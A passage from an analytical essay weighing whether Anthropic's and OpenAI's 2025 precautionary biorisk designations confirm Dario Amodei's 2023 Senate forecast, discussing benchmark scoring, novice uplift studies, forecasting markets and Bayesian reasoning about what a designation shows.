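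The low human score is partly due to the marking. In the version that SecureBio recommends, each question comes with several statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect one. Suppose each question had five statements, each judged independently. An expert who judged 74% of the statements correctly would get 22% of the questions right, and someone who judged 85% correctly would get 44%. On these assumptions, a model with twice the experts' score would be better at judging each statement, but not twice as good.

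The answer format can also hide progress. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared two sets of results for o3 and its predecessor, o1. Both models scored 59% when OpenAI tested them in an easier format with one correct choice per question. When SecureBio tested them in its recommended format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores in the easier format may have reached a ceiling. OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

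Anthropic used the harder format and set its threshold at the experts' 22.1%. Opus 4 scored slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower, and all three scored above the experts. Anthropic called the test saturated, meaning that it could no longer usefully distinguish models. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake, because even the best model at the time was far from a perfect score. The test can still measure whether models are improving, but it no longer served Anthropic's narrower purpose, because once a model has passed the experts, this threshold can't help clear that model or any stronger one.

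Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than other public biology tests. They contrast it with the part of LAB-Bench in which a model has to find errors added to published laboratory procedures. A real attacker could read the correct procedure. Another common test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of textbook-style questions about hazardous knowledge. Beating experts on the Virology Capabilities Test's hard, practical questions is better evidence, and Ho and Berg think it gives the claim of novice uplift some credibility. They remain skeptical of inferring uplift from any multiple-choice test, because such tests leave out many complications of real work.

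### ChatGPT agent's results

In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent performed similarly to o3. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, the agent did no better than earlier models, though even the older GPT-4o beat the average human score of 40%. On 108 questions about errors in laboratory procedures, it did better than the other models but fell below the median score of 42% among 19 scientists with doctorates. On a third test, which covered unwritten knowledge and troubleshooting, all the models beat the 80th-percentile expert score of 63%, but none reached the experts' consensus score of 80%. OpenAI published no score on any of these tests that would have put the model at High.

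Eight people from SecureBio tested a version of the agent without safety training. They found it roughly as good as o3 on most tasks but better at finding and combining many sources, an ability they thought would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. On ten very difficult questions that required this, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over repeated attempts. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so another model could easily look better on them, and ten questions is a small sample. In a separate sample from the Virology Capabilities Test, the agent succeeded and failed on the same groups of questions as o3.

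OpenAI also invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the version that had no safety training. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 on average, and saw substantial potential for uplift. But they thought the main beneficiaries would be graduate students and researchers from neighboring fields who already had laboratory experience. They thought an inexperienced user, such as an undergraduate who knew some biology, would still need practical skills and judgment. The model also made errors that could waste months of work and thousands of dollars, even for a partly experienced person. These opinions are stronger evidence of uplift for semi-skilled users than for novices, the group the High threshold concerns.

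In a follow-up post, *ChatGPT Agent* (2025), Stein-Perlman argues that OpenAI had not ruled out dangerous capabilities in its earlier models either. On SecureBio's test, o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their specialties, and Stein-Perlman complains that OpenAI never explained why this did not amount to meaningful uplift. The test results support comparing ChatGPT agent with o3. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High but not o3, although the measured difference between them was small except in research using many sources. The new designation is consistent with OpenAI's reasoning that small gains add up, but it was not a response to a sudden jump in the scores.

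### The novice study

OpenAI also ran a controlled study with novices, which it reported in the safeguards section of the system card rather than as a test of whether the model had reached the High threshold. Experienced testers without biosafety backgrounds tried out the method first. OpenAI then used a vendor to recruit contractors trained in science or engineering fields other than biology.

Each person took two 60-minute quizzes with 10 to 15 long-answer questions about creating a known biological threat, one quiz with ChatGPT agent and one with search engines and other ordinary resources. On the first of two topics, 38 people without the agent averaged 44.7%, and 48 people with it averaged 50.5%. On the second, 48 without it averaged 37.8%, and 33 with it averaged 36.9%.

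OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as a Cohen's *d* of 0.6. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If that spread is 20 points, a *d* of 0.6 is a difference of 12 points. OpenAI tested whether the true effect exceeded 0.6 and reported *p* = 0.95 for the first topic and *p* = 0.99 for the second.

The high *p*-values come from a test of whether the effect was larger than 0.6, not whether there was any uplift at all. A value close to 1 means that the observed difference was well below that benchmark. If OpenAI had instead tested whether the effect was smaller than 0.6, the same data would have given *p*-values of about 0.05 and 0.01. The study is therefore fairly good evidence against a large effect on these quizzes, but it does not rule out a smaller one. A rough calculation from the published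 margins puts the effect between a loss of 3 points and a gain of 15 on the first topic, and between a loss of 13 and a gain of 11 on the second.

The more important limit is that participants in OpenAI's study used a version of the planned product, whereas Anthropic had removed Claude's safeguards for its planning trial. OpenAI's study therefore tested how much help a novice could get through the product, and OpenAI later cited it as evidence that its safeguards were working. A highly capable model could still have given little help under those conditions because it refused to answer. The result is reassuring about the release but is much weaker evidence about the High threshold, which concerns the model's capability. It also doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure of 2.53 times, since the companies tested different models under different conditions. OpenAI gave participants an hour for each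 quiz, while Anthropic allowed up to two days for a plan.

### Weak evidence and a justified precaution

Ho and Berg reviewed biological testing at eight AI companies, four of which had published no evidence of any. They concluded that low scores on the public tests are a good sign that a model adds little risk, while high scores are "highly ambiguous". By June 2025 the leading models had outscored human experts on most of these tests, so the scores could no longer provide much reassurance.

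Outsiders could not check most of the other tests. Without the rubric for the planning trial, they cannot tell whether the extra marks people earned with Opus 4 were for the hardest parts of a plan or for details that any patient person could look up. Ho and Berg accept that publishing some of the missing details could help an attacker, but they doubt that this risk explains every omission, because the range of possible scores, for instance, seems harmless to disclose. They add that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, since a finding of danger brings costs and delay. Reed and colleagues found similar gaps in reports on Opus 4, o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three reports included an example question from its chemical and biological tests or specified concrete results that would have overturned its conclusions.

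Ho and Berg also considered two objections to the claim that language models add much biological risk: novices lack hands-on skill, and they lack a suitable laboratory. They thought the importance of hands-on skill might be somewhat overstated, and that some people already had access to equipment. But they agreed that the companies' tests did not answer either objection, and they expected that doing so would require trials in real laboratories.

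They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that Anthropic was "largely justified" in applying the ASL-3 safeguards. These conclusions are consistent because it takes much stronger evidence to show that a capability exists than to justify guarding against it.

A hypothetical example shows why safeguards can be justified before tests confirm a capability. Suppose the evidence leaves a 20% chance that a model could give novices serious help. The tests have not shown the capability, since the model is four times as likely to lack it. Suppose also that releasing a capable model without safeguards would cause 100 units of harm on average, and that effective safeguards would cause 5 units through their expense and the research they block. The expected harm without safeguards is 20% of 100, or 20 units,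 so the safeguards are justified, and they would be at any probability above 5%.

Ho and Berg's case for the precaution relied on tests that covered a fair part of the work of developing a weapon, and on results that made the danger plausible. Poor testing alone would not justify the precaution, because a company could run uninformative tests on an obviously harmless model. A low score on a good rule-out test could have reduced the probability of danger enough to make the safeguards unnecessary. Anthropic had no comparable reassurance, because Opus 4 had beaten experts on practical virology and more than doubled the control group's score in the planning trial. People who agree about these results can still disagree about the precaution if they differ over how much harm an attack would do or how much the safeguards hinder legitimate biologists.

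## What the 2023 forecasts claimed, and whether a designation fulfils them

Amodei's Senate testimony comes closest of the 2023 warnings about AI and biology to a testable forecast, because it gave a timeframe. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI systems could supply the harder steps in using biology to cause harm. Amodei reported that some of those steps require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, and that the systems of 2023 could fill in some of them, "but incompletely and unreliably". He saw "a substantial risk" that, without appropriate guardrails, systems would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" within two to three years, which could greatly widen the range of people with the technical capability for a large-scale attack.

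The warning has five parts, and each needs its own evidence.

| Part | What Amodei said | What would fulfil it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI systems can fill in all the missing pieces | A model without safeguards reliably supplies every hard step | The best models still fail at a necessary step |
| Hedge | "Substantial risk" | A good share of many similar warnings come true | Almost none of them do |
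| Window | Systems expected in two to three years | The capability exists by 25 July 2026 | It arrives later, or never |
| Condition | No appropriate guardrails | Someone can use a capable model without working safeguards | Nothing: if safeguards always hold, the forecast goes untested |
| Consequence | Many more people could have the technical capability to attack | People who could not do the work before can do it with a model | They still cannot do it, even with a capable model |

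Amodei's forecast leaves the capability unclear because he spoke both of knowledge missing from textbooks and of steps in a production process. On the first reading, a model fulfils the forecast by explaining every difficult step correctly, while on the second it has to get a person through each step, including the work at the bench. A model might be able to explain the steps years before it could guide someone through them, or it might never be able to provide that guidance.

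He called the forecast a "straightforward extrapolation". In the same testimony, he estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. His rough measure of a system's power was the product of the three, which on these figures would grow about 6 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 400 times in two years. But he gave no way of converting that growth into skill at biology, and he described Anthropic's biological findings only in very broad terms, offering senators a private briefing on the rest. Outsiders could see that models were improving quickly but couldn't judge how much more they had to improve to fulfil the forecast.

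Counting from the hearing, the window runs from 25 July 2025 to 25 July 2026. Both designations came slightly before it opened, OpenAI's by eight days, but this hardly matters because a capability that arrived early would still be present during the window. The closing date matters more because Anthropic's firmest statement about novices, in the summary of the Mythos 5.1 system card, came more than five weeks after it, on 1 September 2026. A strict scorer would have to rely on the June and July cards, in which Anthropic only treated its models as having the capability.

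The condition has two possible meanings, because guardrails change what a user can get out of a model but not the model's underlying ability. If Amodei was forecasting what people could do with released products, his forecast remains largely untested, because he described systems without guardrails and the companies released theirs with safeguards. If he was forecasting the ability of the underlying models, testers can check the forecast by removing the safeguards, as Anthropic did for its planning trial. The second reading is better for scoring the forecast, because under it the forecast can be shown to be wrong. It also fits Amodei's worry about thieves and less careful developers, who would not be bound by Anthropic's precautions.

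The consequence Amodei described was that more people "could" have the technical capability for an attack, not that an attack would happen. This still goes well beyond the claim about missing pieces, because a person also needs hands-on skill, materials and equipment.

### The version people quote

At the hearing, Amodei gave a shorter version. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), he told the senators there was a substantial risk that AI systems would supply everything still missing, "enabling many more actors to carry out large scale biological attacks". He left out the condition about guardrails. He also left out the word "could" and the phrase "technical capability", which made the warning easier to mistake for a prediction of attacks. He mentioned safeguards a moment later, but as something Anthropic had already added to its own models.

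Fox News reported this version, and a campaign group quoted it in Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*. The forecast had started to lose its qualifications before Amodei spoke. In his opening remarks, the subcommittee's chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, told the witnesses that "a number of you" had put the timeline for the worst biological dangers at two years. The written text is a better basis for scoring the testimony, because Amodei had room there to say what he meant.

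### Why the forecast is hard to refute

Suppose "substantial risk" meant a 20% chance, and a skeptic at the same hearing had said 5%. If the capability appeared, Amodei would have given that outcome four times the skeptic's probability. If it never appeared, the skeptic's forecast would have been only slightly better, having given that outcome 95% to Amodei's 80%. Amodei therefore stood to gain much more credibility from being right than he would lose from being wrong. The same is true of any warning about something unlikely, and it doesn't make the warning dishonest.

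He did not say what probability he meant by "substantial". If he meant 60%, he gave only a 40% chance that the capability would fail to appear, and its absence would count heavily against his forecast. Two people can accept the same facts and disagree about how well he did because they put different numbers on the word.

The condition also makes the forecast harder to disprove. If nothing bad happens, the safeguards may have worked, or there may never have been anything to guard against. Only tests on models without safeguards can distinguish between those explanations.

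A precautionary designation does not fulfil this forecast. In 2023, Amodei thought there was a serious chance that the capability would exist by 2025 or 2026. In 2025, his company thought it might exist already. The designation was a sensible response to that uncertainty, as closing a road is when it is too dark to see whether it has flooded, but it does not prove that the capability existed.

### Warnings with and without dates

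Another witness at the hearing, the computer scientist Bengio (2023), raised a similar danger in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* but did not say when it would arise. He called using AI to cause harm intentionally "already a possibility with present systems". He thought that current and upcoming systems would probably make dangerous research accessible to many more non-experts, who could, for example, design a biological weapon.

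Bengio did give dates for other things. He thought that AI might match people at most mental tasks within a few years to a couple of decades, and that humans could lose control of an AI system in as little as a few years. He did not apply those dates to his remarks on biology, so they cannot be used to test those remarks. Evidence from 2023 could have challenged his claim about the systems of the day, but he set no later deadline for testing it.

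Bengio cited an experiment in which non-experts had coaxed GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, into giving dangerous biological advice, as evidence that such people could turn AI to harmful ends. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice et al., 2023) described the experiment, in which students without scientific training had an hour to see how far chatbots would help them. No group used only a search engine, so the experiment showed what information chatbots would provide but could not measure uplift. The paper concluded that models would make the most dangerous agents widely accessible, but only after scientists had credibly identified those agents.

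In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, Gopal and colleagues (2023) compared an openly available model with a version whose safeguards they had removed, and the altered version gave participants far more help. They warned that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to obtain pandemic agents, however well the developers had safeguarded the models. Designating Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent did not test this claim about the effects of a release, because both were closed models.

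All four warnings may have been reasonable grounds for precaution, but only Amodei's gave a timeframe, so it is the only one that could have come true on schedule.

### "Approaching" in January 2026

Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026, halfway through his forecast window, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of powerful AI. He wrote that models were "likely now approaching the point" where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, but not in biology, go through the whole process of producing a biological weapon.

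"Approaching" means not there yet, so if the forecast was that models would get someone through every step, its author was saying two and a half years later that it had not come true, though he thought it was close. "Useful in enabling" is also a weaker claim than "enabling", since a tool may be useful for a job that most people still fail to finish.

Elsewhere in the essay he went further, writing that models were approaching "(or may already have reached)" the knowledge needed to create and release such weapons from start to finish. So he thought models might already have the knowledge but probably could not yet guide a non-biologist through the process. His 2023 wording was ambiguous, and his verdict depends on which meaning one picks.

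Amodei also makes a stronger claim about uplift in the essay, writing that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. If he was referring to the planning trial, this description is wrong, because that trial measured scores for written plans rather than the likelihood of success.

He also described the decision about Opus 4 more firmly than Anthropic had at the time. In January he wrote that the measurements led the company to decide the model "needed" ASL-3 protections, but in May 2025 Anthropic had said it was still working out whether they were necessary. A few paragraphs later he came closer to Anthropic's original account, writing that the tests had shown models "starting to get close" to a threshold where they might begin to pose a risk.

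Amodei complains in the essay that skeptics have changed their objection. He writes that in 2023 they said everything dangerous was already on Google, and that when models began to provide more than that, they retreated to saying models could not help from start to finish. He has a point about the first objection. Models that outscore virologists on practical questions are hard to reconcile with the idea that a chatbot only repeats what a search engine finds, and anyone who expected models to add nothing forecast less accurately than he did. But he most needs to answer the later objection, because he forecast that models would fill in *all* the missing pieces.

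By the time the window closed in July 2026, the evidence had grown somewhat stronger. Anthropic was treating Mythos 5 and Opus 5 as having CB-1 capability, and reported that Mythos 5 could save even specialists substantial time. The claim about knowledge looked plausible, although nobody had established that a model could supply every piece reliably. Anthropic had not determined that a model could take a novice through the whole process. On a fair reading, Amodei's testimony was right about the direction, and perhaps about the speed, but its central claim was unproven at the deadline. He also has a stake in how that claim is judged, since he runs the company that sets the threshold and reports on the tests.

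### The AI Digest survey

A forecast should be easier to score if explicit criteria for what will count are set in advance. The ruling on whether the event happened is called the resolution. AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, ran a survey of such questions between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. One question was whether OpenAI would, by the end of 2025, report a model as scoring High or above on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk before safeguards. The median forecaster gave this a 30% chance.

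According to a review that Epoch AI wrote with the survey's organizers, half of the 421 respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Even so, most thought that OpenAI would probably not report High biological risk within a year.

Sources disagree about how far OpenAI's CBRN rating had to rise. Epoch AI gives the starting level as Medium. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, an update on the survey, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) say that o1-preview, OpenAI's reference model for the questions, scored Low on CBRN and Medium on cybersecurity. This must be a mistake, and they seem to have swapped the two ratings. The survey asked whether each rating would *exceed* o1-preview's, and set the bar at High for CBRN and Medium for cybersecurity. A bar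 of Medium makes sense only if cybersecurity started at Low, and a bar of High is one level above Medium. The forecasters were therefore considering a rise of one level, which makes the 30% look lower than it would for a rise of two.

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework on which the question rested. It dropped radiological and nuclear risks from the category and moved help for experts developing new threats up to the Critical level. In May, Binksmith and two colleagues announced that they could not resolve the question and would mark it ambiguous, but by the end of the year it had resolved yes. Eli Lifland, one of the three, was in charge of decisions on how questions resolved, as he explains in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

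A yes is defensible because the old and new definitions of High are similar. Under the old framework, a model could reach High by giving meaningfully better help that would enable anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a CBRN threat. The new definition concerns novices and known biological or chemical threats. But the organizers had asked about a model that OpenAI *reported as having* a High score, and OpenAI had said only that it would *treat* ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High. To rule yes, the organizers had to count that precaution as a reported score. A stricter judge could have kept to "ambiguous", or even ruled no.

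The forecasting site Metaculus ran a version of the same question. An early forecast from only nine people in Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) put the chance at 40%. In July 2026, almost seven months after the deadline, Metaculus still showed a 10% chance and no resolution, although its companion questions on cybersecurity and model autonomy had both resolved yes. A forecaster who expected the new framework to prevent a yes resolution would also have given a low probability, whatever they thought about the models.

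Epoch AI drew a conclusion about biology from the survey's yes answer. Its review argues that forecasters "specifically underestimated" how much language models could help, and that their doubts about meaningful uplift to non-experts "turned out wrong", because GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, "seems to have met this bar". The review cites no trial of GPT-5.2 to support this. OpenAI's published wording does not support it either, at least for the earlier models, since the company had said it lacked definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent or GPT-5 could provide such uplift. Unless OpenAI had found much firmer evidence about GPT-5.2 in the following months, Epoch AI was treating an unconfirmed suspicion as a finding. It was also less cautious than its own researchers Ho and Berg had been in June, when they found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs.

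A single yes also doesn't show that 30% was too low. Events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten, and it would take many such questions to show that these forecasters were badly calibrated. Their written reasons are more informative. Many thought it would be hard for a model to help develop a truly novel threat, and Epoch AI agrees. It also suspects that some overrated OpenAI's incentive to underreport the danger, so they may have misjudged the company even though they were right about the models.

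### The argument on Manifold

Users of Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions they write themselves, had a similar dispute about Anthropic. Several markets depended on whether a model "was" ASL-3, and after Claude Opus 4 launched, their creators had to decide whether a precautionary designation counted.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was the first to rule. He had promised to use his best judgment and give large weight to Anthropic's statements, and he resolved his Manifold market, *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3*, as yes on 23 May 2025, the day after Anthropic's announcement. The previous year's version, *Will any LLM released by EOY 2024 be dangerously ASL-3*, had resolved no. One trader objected that the question concerned a model's capabilities rather than its safeguards, and quoted Anthropic's statement that it had not yet determined whether Opus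 4 had passed the threshold. Another user replied that having to deploy the precautions made a model ASL-3.

The objection was sound about biology, but resolving the market to yes may still have been correct. The market used Anthropic's 2023 definition, under which a model could qualify either by substantially raising the risk of catastrophic misuse or by showing "low-level autonomous capabilities". Mowshowitz had said that he would count a model as autonomous if reasonable people would be tempted to give it real tasks with real stakes. By May 2025 a judge could have said yes on autonomy alone. The market's result is therefore poor evidence about novice uplift, even for someone who accepts the ruling.

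A stricter market, Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3*, required Anthropic to say so "clearly, credibly, and without hedging". Its creator planned to resolve it yes because of Opus 4, but decided to wait for a final determination after a trader pointed out the company's precautionary wording. With the question still open, traders put the chance of a yes at 89%.

The creator of another Manifold market had asked whether a model would first qualify for ASL-3 through misuse or through autonomy. In May 2025, the creator's answer on whether Opus 4 qualified was "a bit dicey, but I think not yet". In November, the creator proposed to count Claude Opus 4.5 because Anthropic said in its system card that it had "determined ASL-3 safeguards were appropriate". This was firmer than Anthropic's statement about Opus 4, but it concerned safeguards, which Anthropic's policy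 required even when the capability was merely not ruled out. The creator overlooked this distinction despite having been careful about it with Opus 4.

### A forecast about a test

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a measured result rather than a company announcement. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports its survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the institute asked them, among other things, when a language model would match a top team of virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test. Most of the experts thought this would not happen until after 2030, but SecureBio's testing showed in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level.

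This is a much clearer forecasting error than the 30% in the AI Digest survey. The experts were wrong by at least five years, and anyone with access to the test could check the result without relying on a company's decision about how to describe it.

The institute also asked experts about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if an AI model matched the virologists, but fell back to about 0.4% if strong safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders were also in place.

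The 1.5% is a judgment by people who had misjudged how soon its condition would be met, so the two findings together do not establish that the risk rose fivefold in April 2025. Experts who thought the milestone was years away may also have expected models to be better by then at everything else an attacker needs. Once they learned that a model could reach it in 2025 while still making errors that would waste months of a researcher's work, they might reasonably have concluded that the test was a weaker sign of danger than they had thought.

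Epoch AI cites a 2025 study of this kind as evidence that superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated uplift. The institute's experts clearly underestimated a test score, but that score does not measure uplift.

### Forecasting an announcement or a capability

A company's announcement depends on what its model can do, but also on the company's rules and on when it chooses to act. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 15% chance that a model will have a dangerous capability by the end of the year. If the company applies its safeguards whenever it cannot rule the capability out, it might make a designation 95% of the time for a capable model and 40% of the time for a model that lacks the capability. The forecaster should then expect an announcement with a probability of

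0.15 × 0.95 + 0.85 × 0.40 ≈ 0.48.

If the company instead waits for firm proof, and makes an announcement 60% of the time when a model is capable and only 2% of the time when it isn't, the probability of an announcement falls to about 11%. The forecaster's opinion of the model is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from a forecast of 48% or 11%, or from the survey's 30%, how likely the person thought the capability was.

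The rules can also change after the forecaster answers. OpenAI replaced its framework less than three months after the AI Digest survey closed. Mowshowitz's market used the definition of ASL-3 from Anthropic's 2023 policy, but Anthropic decided on Opus 4's designation under a later rule that required a positive case for safety. That rule made a designation more likely for the same model.

Forecasters can sometimes predict a company's announcement from what the company has already said. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats and that it expected them to cross its threshold "in the near future". After that, a forecaster could expect a High designation without knowing much biology. OpenAI still controlled the timing. It said in April that o3 did not reach High, and in July it treated ChatGPT agent, which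 was only slightly stronger, as if it did. If OpenAI had waited until January 2026 to act, the survey question would have resolved no, even though the same models would have existed.

A forecast about the capability itself would have to state the users, the task, the tools available to the comparison group and how large a difference would count. For example, the question might be whether by 25 July 2026 an independent trial with at least 100 novices would find that those using a model without safeguards completed a specified laboratory task twice as often as those using only the internet. That question might well have gone unanswered, because such a trial is slow and expensive and somebody has to choose to run it. But either answer would have been direct evidence about what Amodei told the Senate.

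## How much a precautionary designation should change belief

People who read the 2025 designations as vindicating the 2023 warnings rely on an argument with three premises:

1. In 2023, Amodei and others warned that AI systems might soon help many more people make biological weapons.
2. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI applied safeguards meant for models that can give such help.
3. A company would accept the cost of those safeguards only if its model probably had the capability.

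If all three are true, the models probably had the capability and the warning was right.

The first two premises are accurate enough. The third, that companies don't guard against abilities their models probably lack, matters most and usually goes unstated. Lawfare needed it to call Opus 4 a "leading indicator of widespread models with dangerous capabilities", because Anthropic had said only that it could not rule the capability out. Epoch AI's review of the AI Digest survey took a similar step when it said GPT-5.2 had shown doubts about help for non-experts to be wrong. OpenAI was less sure, describing GPT-5.2 in December 2025 as "on the cusp" of helping novices create severe biological harm, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*.

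Amodei made a more careful version of the argument in January 2026. His case depends on Anthropic's measurements, which he cited as the reason for the safeguards. But he also described how skeptics had lost one argument after another, and a reader could easily count the safeguards as further evidence against the skeptics.

Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, complains of endless articles about loners using AI to build the next pandemic in a garage, and doubts the danger because so much of what AI produces is inadequate. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a June 2026 guest post for Cremieux, an anonymous biologist accuses Anthropic of making strong claims about biological risk with little public evidence that it is competent in biology. The biologist argues that the burden of proof is on whoever calls a new technology unusually dangerous, and that imagining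 a catastrophe doesn't meet it.

The designations do not vindicate the forecasts, because the companies found only that they could not rule out uplift, which falls short of showing it. The designations are still some evidence, however, and some people who welcomed them neither treated them as proof nor dismissed them. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Teran praised OpenAI's decision to act "even without definitive evidence of risk" as good practice, without claiming that it proved anything about the model.

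### When a precaution makes sense

The earlier example, in which safeguards made sense at a 20% chance of danger, shows why the third premise fails. More generally, let *p* be the probability that a model has the dangerous capability, *C* the cost of the safeguards, and *L* the harm they would avert if the capability is present. The safeguards are worth having when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*.

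If *L* is 50 times *C*, the company should act once *p* exceeds 2%. A company that put the probability at 3% would be right to apply the safeguards even though it was 97% sure that the model lacked the capability. The third premise holds only if the safeguards cost at least half as much as the harm they avert, which hardly anyone who worries about a pandemic believes.

Real values for *C* and *L* are hard to find, but there are rough estimates. Amodei puts the cost of the classifiers at close to 5% of the total cost of running some of Anthropic's models. That excludes the security work and the harm to biologists whose legitimate questions the classifiers block. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives a rough guide to *L*. Its experts thought that if models matched expert virologists, strong safeguards and DNA screening would cut the annual risk of an epidemic killing more than 100,000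 people by about 1.1 percentage points. That reduction would prevent at least 1,100 expected deaths a year. Even with only a 2% chance that the experts were right, the precautions would save about 22 lives a year in expectation. One company's precautions would provide only part of that benefit, because the estimate covers the whole industry and includes DNA screening.

*L* also depends on what other developers do, because a safeguard prevents little harm if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman (2025) points out that a developer only has to stop its model from adding to the help people can already get from open, stolen or poorly protected models. As those models improve, *L* falls and the probability needed to justify the safeguards rises.

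### The weight of a designation

A company that adds safeguards even when the probability of danger is low will add them to many harmless models, so its decision to do so is weak evidence of danger. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence as the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim by this ratio gives the new odds.

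Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could give novices serious help, which is odds of 0.25. If the model has the capability, the company will almost certainly fail to rule it out, so the chance of a designation is 95%. If the model lacks the capability, the tests may still be too poor to clear it, so the chance is 50%. With these invented numbers, a designation changes the odds to

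0.25 × (0.95 / 0.50) = 0.475, which is a probability of about 32%.

A demonstration, such as a well-run trial in which novices do far better with the model than without it, would change belief much more. Suppose a trial would produce that result 60% of the time if the model has the capability, because trials can miss real effects, and 5% of the time if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 12, so the result would raise belief in the capability from 20% to 75%.

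The company might also have ruled the capability out. On the numbers above, it clears 5% of capable models and 50% of harmless ones, for a ratio of 0.1, and belief falls to about 2%. The effect of each kind of evidence also depends on where a person starts:

| Belief beforehand | After a precautionary designation | After a demonstration | After a clean rule-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 39% | 0.5% |
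| 20% | 32% | 75% | 2% |
| 50% | 66% | 92% | 9% |

A skeptic who starts at 5% and a worried person who starts at 50% can therefore both respond correctly to a designation without coming any closer to agreement. Both should have expected the designation anyway. Someone who starts at 20% would have given it a 59% chance before the tests began, and a clean rule-out would have been more informative.

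The 50% rate at which harmless models receive a designation is the least certain number. If the rate were 10%, a designation would raise belief from 20% to 70%, but if it were 90%, belief would rise only to 21%. Outsiders don't know the rate, but Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 on the same day it designated Opus 4, which suggests that the rate was well below 100% in May 2025. It has probably risen since, because developers can no longer use the saturated tests that Ho and Berg described to clear a harmless model. If so, a designation in 2026 is weaker evidence than one in 2025.

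### Counting the same evidence twice

The calculation above applies to someone who hears of the designation and knows nothing else. A person who has read the system card already knows most of what led the company to its decision. If the test results have moved that person from 20% to 32%, it would be a mistake to apply the ratio of 1.9 again for the designation and arrive at 47%, because the company based the designation on the same results.

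A precautionary designation may still add a little evidence for the forecasts. Companies withhold many details of their biological tests, so the designation could reflect a worrying result that only they have seen. But it could also reflect something unrelated to the results, such as Anthropic's early decision to have stricter safeguards ready for its next top model.

A similar problem arises when several companies make such statements. Stein-Perlman recorded that by August 2025, Google DeepMind and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. If these statements were four independent observations about one question, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.9, they would raise belief from 20% to 77%, slightly more than the demonstration did.

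The four designations were far from independent, so together they are stronger evidence than one, but much weaker evidence than four separate investigations. Ho and Berg estimated that automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and companies repeatedly used the same few public sets. If a high score on those questions doesn't mean that a model can help a novice, all the companies that relied on them were wrong for the same reason. Once Anthropic had acted, the others would also have looked careless if they had done nothing about a model of similar strength.

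The change in the companies' position was also smaller than it appeared. Stein-Perlman notes that until May 2025 they had said their models lacked dangerous capabilities, and argues that they had not shown this either. A company that first denies such capabilities without adequate evidence, then says its model might have them, may have changed its standard of proof more than its model.

Evidence from outside bodies would be more independent. Ho and Berg suggest giving more weight to tests by government institutes in Britain and the United States, SecureBio, and the research organization RAND. But they add that these groups test less often and may not get access to the newest models before release.

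Anthropic's designation is also weaker as confirmation of Amodei's forecast because the same company made both. Anthropic warned of the danger, wrote a policy to catch it, ran the tests and judged the results. Perrigo wrote in May 2025 that Anthropic had warned of these risks so persistently that in 2023 it pledged to hold back certain models until it had suitable safeguards, and that Opus 4 was the policy's first real test. Anthropic might not have written the policy if it hadn't given those warnings, and it would not have made the designation without the policy, whatever the model could do.

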